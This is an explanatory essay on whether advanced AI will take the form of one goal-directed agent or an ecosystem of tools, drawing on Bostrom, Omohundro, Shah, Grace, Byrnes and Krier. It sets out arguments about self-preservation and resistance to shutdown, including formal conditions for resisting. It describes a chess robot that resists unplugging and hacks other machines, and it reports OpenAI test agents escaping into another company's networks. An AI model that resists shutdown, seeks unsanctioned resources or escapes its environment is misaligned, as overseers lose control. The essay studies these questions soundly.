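# One agent or many tools: how to model advanced AI, and what each model implies for preparedness

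## What counts as an agent, a tool and an ecosystem

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what form it will take. Some expect a single powerful agent with its own goals. Others expect many models, products and agents that do what people ask, within markets and institutions that mostly exist already. Séb Krier works at Google DeepMind on policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do), and he leans towards the second view. In September 2025 he wrote that talk of future AI systems as self-sovereign entities "feels like a category error". He doubted that anyone should take such entities for granted, though he did not call them impossible.

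The disagreement matters in practice because a government that expects one runaway agent will probably choose different protections from a government that expects a million mediocre ones. The two camps also use the words "agent", "tool" and even "one" in different senses, which makes their disagreement harder to follow.

### From a model to an ecosystem

An AI that books travel is a favourite example in the press, as the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, notes at the start of *Artificial Intelligence in the Agentic Age* (2026). Such a product is built on a *model*, a trained AI system defined by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model alone takes in text or images and produces text or images, so it can describe a flight to Lisbon but cannot pay for one.

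To let a model book a trip rather than only describe one, developers build a *scaffold* around it, which is software that gives the model a memory, tools such as a web browser and a payment card, and a loop that feeds back the result of each step so that the model can choose the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A model with such a scaffold is an *agent*, an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal, whoever set it. Asked for a trip to Lisbon, the travel agent searches for flights, finds that the cheap one has sold out, tries the day before without being told to, checks the customer's calendar and pays.

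A scaffold can change a model's behaviour enough to make the bare model a poor guide to how the agent will behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the two differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, so a model's answers about what it would do don't establish what an agent built on it will do. The paper's evidence is preliminary, by its own account. Even so, a regulator who tests only the model has not established that the agent is safe.

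If ten thousand customers use the travel agent at the same moment, there is one model and ten thousand *instances*, running copies that each have their own context and task. Counting instances is harder than it sounds. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how successive replies in one conversation can come from servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles many conversations in parallel. A product may even switch models partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider which of these things, if any, could be a mind. One of the answers they favour is the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of where the hardware is. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the "thread", which survives a change of model. The virtual instance is usually the natural unit for planning too, because it is what has a task.

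The travel company might split the job between three agents, with one looking for flights, another for hotels and a third checking what both spend. That is a *multi-agent system*. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for systems in which several co-ordinated agents break down a task and share it out, though most writers use the phrase more loosely. An *ecosystem* is wider and includes the airlines' pricing software, the bank's fraud checks, rival booking products, the firms behind all of these, and the travellers. Nobody designed the ecosystem as a whole, so nobody is in a position to redesign it the way the travel company can redesign its own three agents.

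### How an agent can also be a tool

Computer scientists have never agreed on one definition of "agent". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven influential ones. The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Two others differ on whose goals an agent pursues, the same point that divides planners today. Franklin and Graesser (1997) required an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) had agents act "to meet their design objectives". "AI agents are coming" therefore means that a new kind of actor is arriving under Franklin and Graesser's definition, but only that a new product is arriving under Wooldridge's.

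Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose rating agents on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect the world), goal complexity and generality. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which in practice means how little step-by-step guidance a system needs. So a very autonomous agent may still be working on a goal that a customer typed in.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities, running from representing the environment through planning and learning to autonomy, and grant a robot vacuum cleaner a small degree of agency. They say that operators mostly set the goals of today's AI agents, leaving the agents free to choose only sub-goals and plans. They add that agency does not require this limit, since people and other animals also revise their final goals.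 The opposing camps tend to quote these two points separately. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, survey eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and find persistent differences in how they define agentic AI.

For comparing these positions, a *tool* is a system whose goals are set by a person or organisation that is accountable for it and can stop its use. By this definition, the travel agent is both an agent and a tool. It would stop being a tool if nobody accountable for it set its goals, or if nobody could switch it off.

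Switching off gets harder by stages, which Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out as four levels. At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing power, and revoking a password ends the matter. At Level 2 the agent earns its keep. Its expected revenue covers its operating cost,

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}},$$

where the cost includes model calls, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. A Level 2 agent can be rich and still vulnerable, because it runs on a particular host and the host can pull the plug. At Level 3 it copies itself to new hosts faster than anyone removes the copies, so that $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$. At Level 4 it also rewrites its strategies and code as platforms change their rules. An agent that reaches the top is fully *self-sovereign*: it pays for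 and sustains its own operation, and no human owner is in control. Qu and colleagues knew of no such agent in April 2026, though they considered one a near-term possibility.

The term "self-sovereign" does not specify where an agent's goal came from. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that pursue objectives their developers chose and do not rewrite them. If a developer tells an agent to make money and then loses the ability to stop it, the agent is not a tool, but its goal is still the developer's, so it does not have ends of its own in any strong sense.

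A self-sovereign agent also differs from a *rogue* one, meaning an agent that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the test environment and into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's approval. They were rogue but not self-sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers the whole time and staff could have cut the power. An agent could also be self-sovereign without being rogue, if it did exactly what its maker hoped.

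### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Some of these arguments still use an older vocabulary from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sorts powerful AI into four "castes". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* summarises them for a reading group. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool is a system that nobody designed to pursue goals. For example, an oracle would name the cheapest flight to Lisbon, a genie would book it, and a sovereign would manage the customer's travel for the year without waiting to be asked.

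Bostrom's terms "tool" and "sovereign" can mislead a modern reader. His "tool" has no goals, whereas people who now say that agents can remain tools mean that someone else sets the agents' goals and keeps control of them. His "sovereign" need not support itself financially or have escaped anyone's control. Grace points out that an AI with an ordinary office job and no plans to take over the world would count as one.

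Bostrom saw the castes as different approaches to keeping control. He did not think they differed much in what they could ultimately do, since each could more or less imitate the others. Grace suggests that they differ mainly in how far a system acts on a set of preferences and how far humans have a continuing say in what it does. She adds that the two are broadly substitutes, because the more a person directs a machine, the less it has to direct itself. That trade-off is the commercial reason to loosen oversight, since a travel agent that asks for approval at every step saves the customer very little time.

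### How many systems, and whose ends

Krier's phrase "self-sovereign entities" suggests one large creature with a will. That image combines two assumptions, that only one system matters and that its ends are its own. There could instead be many systems that matter, and whether there is one or many, they could pursue their own ends or someone else's, which gives four cases.

| | Someone else's ends | Its own ends |
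|---|---|---|
| **One system** | Imagined: a single model does most of a country's office work on the orders of whoever controls it | Imagined: one system, far ahead of all others, pursues a goal that nobody gave it |
| **Many systems** | Real: today's market of assistants, coding agents and travel agents | Imagined: a population of agents that copy themselves, with goals that drift from one generation to the next |

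Most of the public argument contrasts one system that has its own ends with many systems that serve people. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi observes that most discussions of AGI assume a single system. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute instead described advanced AI as a range of services, in which even speeding up AI research would not require an AGI agent.

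The two remaining cells get too little attention. A single obedient system is a tool by any definition, and the danger comes from the person giving it orders. If there were many agents with their own goals, there would be no single system to shut down. So even if someone is persuaded that AI will be many systems rather than one, they can't yet conclude whether those systems will be under control.

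Real cases can be hard to place in the grid. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, a blockchain experiment in which AI agents compete and reproduce. When the market value of an agent's digital tokens reaches a threshold, the agent produces two "children", and agents that do badly die out. This seems to belong in the bottom-right cell, except that holders of the parent's tokens vote on the children's characteristics and purpose, so humans still set the purposes, at least formally. But which lines survive depends on the market price, and it isn't obvious that the voters' purposes would prevail over that pressure across many generations.

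Truth Terminal, a chatbot that runs a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, is a borderline case involving a single system. Qu and colleagues count it as partly self-sovereign. They note that most agents of this type depend on a single source of income, typically joke currencies, and would struggle if a platform changed its rules. A wallet is evidence of some financial independence, but very weak evidence about whose ends the chatbot serves.

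The categories in the grid also have blurry boundaries. Ten thousand instances of one model are numerically many, but if they shared aims and co-ordinated closely they would act as one, and Chai and Railton allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. It is just as unclear which ends are a system's own and which it was given. An AI travel agent that decides to keep its login alive overnight, because it cannot finish the booking otherwise, has formed a sub-goal that no one gave it. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether enough such sub-goals would amount to the system having ends of its own.

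### Describing, forecasting and recommending

"AI is a tool" can be a description of today's products, a prediction about future ones or advice about how to treat them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explicitly present the claim that AI is normal technology as all three: a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription. Krier combines two of these in a sentence from November 2025, which a blog reproduced under the title *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025). He writes that he does not think the story of AI as a singular entity is "correct or helpful". The story could be one without the other, since a story that is probably false may still be helpful for planning if ignoring it could do enough harm.

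People mix these views. Qu and colleagues forecast agents that no owner controls, but recommend that the law keep some liability on the humans who enable or profit from them, because full legal personhood for the agents could shield those humans. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Krier co-wrote, calls for safeguards against "patchwork AGI", general capability that first appears in a group of co-operating agents. Its argument assumes only that this might happen. Many people who worry about a single runaway agent would agree that the software on their laptop is a tool.

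Each use also requires different evidence. We can test a description against what AI systems do now, but that evidence bears on a forecast only with an argument about whether the future will resemble the present. A recommendation also depends on what happens if the forecast behind it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, for example, that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. This is a fair argument, but others can argue in the same way that treating AI as normal would be ruinous if it turns out not to be.

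### Why definitions of AGI differ

Like "agent", "AGI" is defined in different ways, and money can depend on the definition. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* traces the main ones. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term with Shane Legg from 2002, wanted a name for a research community tired of narrow, single-task AI. His definition required self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" as well as problem-solving. Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a mathematical definition, and in 2008 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns new skills and considers the automation of familiar tasks irrelevant. OpenAI's mission statement describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform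 humans at most economically valuable work", while its agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a figure of $100 billion in profits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the term and says "powerful AI".

These definitions differ because their writers needed them for different purposes: a manifesto, a theorem, a benchmark and a contract. They have also changed with the technology. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI once meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including fixing a car, and that people dropped physical tasks from the definition when robotics fell behind. Later definitions required only that a machine do most of the economically valuable work people do at a computer.

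The choice of AGI definition can favor one side of the dispute between one agent and many tools. OpenAI's definition requires a high degree of autonomy. Google DeepMind's 2024 "Levels of AGI" paper leaves autonomy out and grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A system that does nothing until someone asks it a question could be an AGI under DeepMind's definition but not under OpenAI's, so two people who agree on every fact about that system might still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

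## The case for modelling advanced AI as one agent

People who model advanced AI as one agent mostly argue from what happens to a system as it gets better at producing results, rather than from how today's products look. They argue that such a system stops wasting effort on conflicting aims. It also has reason to seek money, access and continued operation, because these help with almost any aim. And because it is software, it can copy itself and pool what the copies learn. The first two points bear on whether an AI would have aims of its own, and the third on whether there would be one AI or many.

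### Money pumps and consistent preferences

Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. The system then holds A again, is $3 poorer, and would accept the first offer a second time. Economists call a series of trades like this a money pump.

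An agent with circular preferences can waste resources even when nobody exploits it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. That person drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up any better off by their own standards.

A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplies the other half of the argument. Take a system that can rank any two gambles, whose rankings never run in a circle, and that meets two further conditions on how it handles probabilities. Then there is some function $u$, its utility function, such that the system always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

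$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$. So a system that has removed all its inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximising a single number, which is close to what people mean by an agent with a goal.

Omohundro noted that market competition and evolution only create pressure to fix mistakes that rivals are currently exploiting. He expected an AI that could rewrite itself to look for every weakness anyone might exploit, as long as the repairs took few resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was less sure. He considered a case similar to the money pump, in which a clever bookie exploits someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. He pointed out that an agent that never meets such a bookie loses little by staying inconsistent and saves itself some thinking. Bostrom seems right, though an AI that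 constantly trades with other AIs would often meet agents that could exploit its inconsistencies.

The same pressure applies to groups. Suppose the travel company's flight agent and hotel agent each protect their own budget, and moving a trip by one day would cost the flight agent $20 and save the hotel agent $50. The flight agent refuses, so the company misses a net saving of $30. A single agent managing both budgets would have moved the trip, but so would two agents if the hotel agent could pay the flight agent $25. Pressure against waste therefore pushes a group towards either acting as one agent or trading well. People who expect one agent need a further reason to think that merging works better than trading.

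### Shah's reply and the answers to it

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the theorem permits too much. Whatever a system does, someone can write down a utility function that it maximises perfectly:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $a$ is the next action. A robot that lies on the floor twitching at random scores 1 at every moment under its own version of this function, and any other behaviour would score less. The robot therefore maximises expected utility perfectly, yet it is harmless. So a system's coherence does not show that it pursues a goal in the ordinary sense, let alone a dangerous one. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that, logically, any history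 of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

The money pump argument has the same gap. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris, pays again to fly home, and ends up where they started with less money. The airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted a few days in Paris. Similarly, the system that lost $3 might have wanted that exact series of swaps.

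Grace nonetheless thinks Shah's conclusion is weaker than people take it to be. She first answers that the argument is about logical possibility, while planners care about probability. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely.

Grace's second answer is that a system isn't necessarily coherent inside just because an observer can rationalise its behaviour. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happy to sit there, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look identical from outside, but the second will probably drive off eventually. An AI can be like the second car. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then takes $1 off for agreeing to come only in the evenings. The user now pays $6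 for a membership that excludes the morning classes the upgrade was meant to add. The assistant may have wanted that sequence, but more likely it likes gyms, better gyms and money, and weighs them differently each time. In that case, the assistant, its maker or its user has a reason to fix the inconsistency.

Repairs of this kind also tend to leave a system wanting roughly what it wanted before, but pursuing it more forcefully because it wastes less. A system that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will more plausibly settle on twelve than come to value one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. Grace concludes that there is a force towards goal-directed behaviour, but explicitly doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She doesn't know how strong the force is, and observes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent.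 The argument may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences.

Another answer is that training favours AIs that pursue outcomes. Developers reward an AI for results, such as code that passes its tests, a proof that checks, or a flight booked for a customer. An AI that valued an exact sequence of twitches for its own sake would score badly, and training would remove that preference. This seems to apply to imitators' designs as much as to the leading models, since everyone who trains agents grades them on outcomes. Shah does not dispute this. He thought people were quite likely to build goal-directed agents, and denied only that a theorem about rational choice shows that they will. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals.

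Shah is right on the narrower point, but this weakens his opponents' case less than it first seems. The theorem describes how a system with a goal would organise its preferences. The claim that advanced AI will have a goal rests instead on how developers train AI and what customers pay for, both of which could change.

### From a long task to money, access and staying on

The second step, *instrumental convergence*, applies to agents that pursue outcomes. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He lists five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, getting smarter, improving technology and gaining resources.

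Suppose an agent's task is to keep a company's travel costs as low as possible for ten years. Most of the savings depend on what it does in the future, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down early. Fares are cheaper months ahead, so having cash in hand lets it save more. It could save even more if it could read everyone's calendar and sign contracts, which gives it a reason to seek wider access. If the finance director plans to reassign it to buying office furniture, it can foresee that travel costs would rise, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Nobody gave the agent these aims, and it would have developed much the same ones if its task had been to cure a disease.

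The reasoning about shutdown fits in one line. Let $p_{\text{on}}$ be the chance that the task succeeds if the agent keeps running, $p_{\text{off}}$ the chance if someone switches it off, and $c$ the cost of resisting, measured in lost chances of success. An agent that cares only about the task resists when

$$p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}} > c.$$

The agent's reason to stay on disappears if an equally good copy takes over the same task, because $p_{\text{off}}$ then equals $p_{\text{on}}$. Bostrom makes this point about software in general, arguing that an agent that can duplicate itself has reason to preserve its goal but need not care about any particular running copy.

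Omohundro argued that unless its designers were very careful, a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, copy itself to other machines and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would store its data in several places, watch for deception and, above all, guard its utility function, since someone might change it to include checkers. The same piece notes that the robot could also learn that the internet connects it to other computers, and break into them to play better. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute this logic, though his nine-year-old nephew follows it easily.

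None of this requires an instinct for survival, and Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests one. Most people, for example, file a tax return without any drive to do so, because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

A modest goal doesn't obviously help either. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use spare resources to check that there are 32, and then check the check. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and faces no penalty for checking, it keeps going. A designer can prevent this by penalising the use of resources or by telling the agent when to stop, but this is hard to specify for a task like "keep travel costs low".

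Omohundro's argument concerns systems that can represent the effects of their actions on the world, so the behaviour of chess programs is weak evidence against it. Chess programs have been far better than any human for decades, and none has tried to stop its owner from shutting it down. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, explains that this is because such a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space of the game. This is a good objection to Omohundro's chess example, but an agent that reads email and runs commands on a server can represent its own shutdown. Finding out whether such agents act on that requires observing them.

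A subtler qualification comes from Shulman (2010), who asked what happens when an AI might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. The AI would compare the expected result of a fight with the result of co-operating, and fight only if

$$p\,U_{\text{win}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{lose}} > U_{\text{co-operate}}.$$

For example, if winning is worth 100 to the AI, losing 0 and co-operating 60, using force is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If people can easily give it most of what it seeks, so that co-operating is worth 95, the chance must be above 95%. An AI can therefore have a reason to acquire resources without having a reason to take them by force. Shulman suggested that where nobody can build a reliably safe AI, building one whose demands are easy to satisfy would still reduce the risk.

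Bostrom derives the most alarming version of his thesis, unlimited expansion, for a *singleton*, a superintelligent agent with no serious opposition. He says that competition between agents of similar power could qualify the thesis in ways that nobody yet understood well. Because the most alarming version assumes that a single agent has already prevailed, it can't be used as evidence that one will.

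Critics complain that this case rests on theory rather than evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), answering opponents who say their work will destroy the world, took Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a standard statement of the case. They expected evidence but found vague theory illustrated with parables. That is a reasonable objection to how confident the conclusion is. It is less damaging to the inference that an AI with a long task has an interest in staying switched on, which is short enough to check by hand and makes testable predictions.

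### Minds that copy and merge

The argument so far would also apply to a million separate agents, each with its own goal. Expecting a single agent requires a different argument, made most clearly in a reply to Krier.

In December 2025 Krier posted five "half-baked thoughts" about systems made of many agents, which the blog Marginal Revolution reproduced. The first was that people probably shouldn't expect a "single genius model" to do all the work and come up with every innovation, because running a model costs money (its inference cost) and a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). The second was that people overrate individual intelligence, since most innovations come from co-operation in organisations and competition in markets. Third, he thought people could still gain plenty from existing models, mainly by organising them better. Fourth, he thought that once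 many agents interact, institutions and culture start to matter, including which rules apply, what is rewarded or punished, and who settles conflicts. Fifth, he expected most of the value to come from products, which adapt a model's raw power to what a particular group of users needs.

The LessWrong essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* quotes the first, second and fifth points and rejects the view behind them. It omits a sentence in which Krier qualified the second point by saying that individual genius matters too and "the smarter the agents the better". The two sides do disagree, but a little less than the essay suggests.

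On products, the essay answers that making a good one is a skill, which a general intelligence could learn as humans do. The essay also appeals to the "Bitter Lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that general methods with more computing power keep beating systems built around human expertise. It claims that every few months someone announces a specialised AI that beats the leading models at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and a few months later the next general model overtakes it. The leading general models were the best at almost every task AI could do, with minor exceptions such as Go. A company with a fixed amount of computing power would therefore do best to spend it on one huge model.

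Its more original argument is that economies, with their currency, prices, contracts and property rights, exist to work around human limits. People can't read each other's minds, learn slowly, lose much of what they know when they try to teach it, and can't practise law and medicine in the same hour. Prices exist because information about what people want and can produce is scattered among them, and contracts exist because nobody can directly verify a promise. An AI that masters contract law could hand over the relevant weights "like copying a file", and copies could fork, work separately and merge again. The essay says that discussing markets for such a mind would be like discussing internet protocols between the neurons of a brain. It argues that economists should ask why AGIs would "remain separate enough to need trade" instead of asking how they will trade.

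This is the further reason that the example of the travel agents' $30 needed. If merging is easy, the hotel agent doesn't need to pay the flight agent anything. But the essay goes too far when it extends the argument to property rights. It says that property rights exist because some goods are rivalrous, meaning that one use excludes another, and chips are rivalrous however well the minds running on them get along. A unified mind would still have to decide which of its tasks got the chips. It could do this by internal planning, as a firm does, so the need for trade might disappear while the scarcity remained. Copying weights therefore doesn't answer Krier's point about inference costs, which concerns that scarcity.

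### Why each instance still needs its own context

One of the best objections, from a reader commenting on the essay, was that it confused capability with context. The reader argued that someone has to tell even the most powerful model about the job in front of it, so no single instance is the best at everything at once, even if the leading models are the best at nearly everything. A billion instances with different contexts are therefore in effect a billion specialists.

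The essayist replied that people differ so much because they can't transfer a lifetime's experience to one another, and that this limit is far weaker for AI. Another commenter doubted this, because you can paste one instance's context into another only until the receiving window is full. You could instead train what each instance learns into the weights, but continual learning of that kind was unsolved, and a model that absorbs new material may lose old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

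The essayist thought a summary would usually be enough. Most people become competent in a new job within six months to three years, and much of what they learn in that time is general to the profession, so an AI would already know it. The rest is largely who the colleagues and clients are and what they want. On this view, betting that job-specific context will matter a lot means betting against the Bitter Lesson again. The commenter guessed that important new contexts will keep appearing at least as fast as any one model can learn them, but neither offered measurements.

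Solving continual learning might make merging harder. A commenter who broadly agreed with the essay pointed out that if each instance updates its own weights as it works, the instances diverge, and a skill learned by one may not work in another. The only safe way to share the skill would then be to clone the whole instance. If instances learned through enormous contexts instead, a skill might be so entangled with the rest of the instance's notes that it would be garbled when extracted. Someone else compared shared weights to shared software libraries, which are useful but take a lot of work to integrate and can give attackers a way in.

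Proprietary information would keep instances apart even if all these problems were solved. A company doesn't want instances working for others to have its internal documents, customers' preferences or trade secrets. Two rival airlines may rent the same model, and each will pay to stop its instances from sharing information with the other's. The essay has no good answer to this, because the barrier is ownership, and more intelligent AI doesn't remove that barrier while the owners can enforce it.

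These objections weaken the idea of one *mind* more than the idea of one *agent*. Bostrom anticipated this distinction in 2012. He wrote that software agents able to swap memories and download skills might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons, and that for some purposes it would be better to count them by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. Soldiers in an army know different things, but the army's enemies still plan for one opponent. Instances with separate contexts can likewise act as one agent if they share a goal. Running on the same weights makes a shared goal plausible, but it is far from proof of one.

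### Economists and the new entrepreneurs

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued in 2025 that training in economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. By AGI he meant a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company, running it for years and learning new skills along the way. He stressed that it did not exist yet. He said economists classify AGI as capital, like injection-moulding machines, when in most respects it would behave like a new population of entrepreneurs.

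Byrnes's central argument is about prices. When more people join an economy, wages needn't fall in the long run, because the newcomers find new things to do. When factories make more of a product, it gets cheaper, because manufacturers learn and scale up. Byrnes argues that both effects would apply to AGI. More AGIs would find more profitable things to do, which would keep up demand for them, and building more of them would bring down their cost. He concludes that there is no price at which the market settles, and that AGIs building AGIs would grow explosively. His precedent is humanity, which grew from a few thousand hominins to eight billion people with an $80 trillion economy, at a pace limited by how slowly humans reproduce.

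He adds that gross domestic product could miss much of the change, since a cheap technology can transform daily life while adding little to measured output. He thinks the most serious omission concerns trade. Introductory economics shows that trading is better than isolation, but it gives less coverage to cases where the stronger party gains even more by killing the weaker and taking what they own, as happened under colonialism.

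Commenters, including some economists, objected. They argued that "no equilibrium" is an odd description of fast growth, because a market can clear at every moment while supply and demand both keep growing. Growth might also be limited by the slowest-growing input, such as chips or electricity. And many economists may simply not expect AI to found companies, which would be a forecast about AI's capabilities rather than a confusion about capital. Byrnes granted part of this, saying that his complaint was about those who had never considered the possibility. At least one economist has admitted to this. After two years of work on the economics of AI, Cunningham (2026) wrote that he hadn't really taken AGI literally until recently, and that if computers could do everything humans do, "things would go bananas".

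*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* examines which assumptions of standard economic models would fail after AGI. The models assume that consumers are human, but an AI that owned capital and spent it on its own projects would also be a consumer. They assume that preferences are fairly stable, but a much more capable AI might shape an adult's preferences as easily as parents shape a five-year-old's. They take property rights as given, but many of these rights are just database entries that a state is willing to enforce. One commenter asked which published conclusions this would overturn, and noted that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking share of income for workers seem to hold regardless. The criticism therefore applies more to economists who predict a mild outcome than to economics as a whole.

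Byrnes's argument supports the claim that advanced AI would have its own ends, but not that it would be one agent. He and the essayist agree that AGI would act on its own account rather than wait for a customer. They don't agree, or at least haven't shown, that there would be only one AGI. Byrnes's population of entrepreneurs would compete, hire and sign contracts, all of which would dwindle if the merging argument is right.

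### What this view predicts

If the merging argument is right, general models should keep taking over what specialised products do, and the advantage of a better scaffold should last months rather than years. Instances of one model should work together more easily than models from rival firms, with less need for contracts or supervision. As experience becomes easier to move between instances, we should see companies replace their many narrow agents with fewer, broader ones.

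If the argument from instrumental convergence is right, agents with very different long tasks will all start to seek money, access, spare copies of themselves and continued operation, without being told to. They will do this more often as tasks get longer and as they get better at foreseeing what would interrupt them. They will resist shutdown less when they expect a successor to finish the job. If they resisted just as much in that case, the more likely cause would be something other than their goals, such as imitation of human stories about robots.

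These predictions are hard to test before agents become highly capable. Bostrom warned that an agent which co-operates because that serves its goal would stop as soon as it expected to do better some other way, and Shulman's comparison implies the same. Good behaviour from an agent too weak to get away with anything else is therefore only slight evidence against the view. It would be much better evidence if highly capable agents working on year-long tasks let people switch them off halfway through, despite having a real chance of preventing it.

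## The claim that treating AI as a self-sovereign being is a category error

In two long posts on the social network X, in September and November 2025, Krier argued that people who imagine AI as a being with goals of its own are mostly mistaken. He starts from how companies build and sell AI and what their customers want from it, whereas the argument for a single agent starts from what a capable system would have reason to do.

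In the September post, excerpted on the blog New Savanna, Krier complained that people treat future AI as "a different species that we need to learn to co-exist with". He argued that an agent can work on something over time and still be a tool. He expected AGI to be a "distributed ecosystem" of models from different companies and governments, each with its own abilities, design and incentives. He called these views "hot and uncertain takes". He had once been much more sympathetic to the species picture, and he now thought it was unproven but not refuted.

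In the November post, *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"*, Krier wrote that AI is alien only in the way that a stock market or a vehicle licensing office is. Each reduces the world to a few standard inputs, such as prices, form entries or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), to handle more information than any person could. On this view, AGI would be a collection of models and products that amplifies the markets and bureaucracies people already live under. The travel agent from the earlier examples fits this description fairly well. Booking a flight to Lisbon involves a language model, the airline's pricing software, a bank's fraud checks and a refund policy that a lawyer wrote, so it would be odd to single out one of these as the being that people must learn to live with.

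Krier also thinks the debate neglects demand. He argues that people concentrate on what the labs can produce and end up with scenarios in which AGIs do things for their own sake, detached from what any human wants. In practice, customers' needs and running costs shape what companies build. A firm that wants its invoices processed will buy whatever does that reliably for the least money, and has no reason to pay for a system with projects of its own. Krier therefore expects many specialised systems and models of varying sizes, and credits Drexler's 2019 report on AI services with anticipating much of this.

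In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that most queries don't need an enormous, expensive model, and that a model does better to use a calculator than to work out sums itself. He then admitted that he had recently asked Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, about electric toothbrushes. This slightly weakens the cost argument, since people will use a large model for trivial things if it is cheap enough.

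Krier's third complaint is that people who worry about AI safety see human-like intent where they should look for incentives. Suppose the travel agent keeps booking the same hotel chain. On this view, we should ask whether the chain pays the travel company a commission, or whether training rewarded bookings that customers didn't cancel, rather than what the agent wants. Either answer suggests a fix. But incentives only explain the behaviour of something that responds to them. A commission influences a hotel salesman because he wants money. If training has made an agent respond to commissions, predicting its next booking requires knowing what it is now trying to get, whichever company's incentives made it that way.

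Krier doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and he denies that he is playing down the risks. He wants people to keep testing and evaluating models, though he thinks the debate focuses on them "a bit" too much.

### Markets, bureaucracies and lossy summaries

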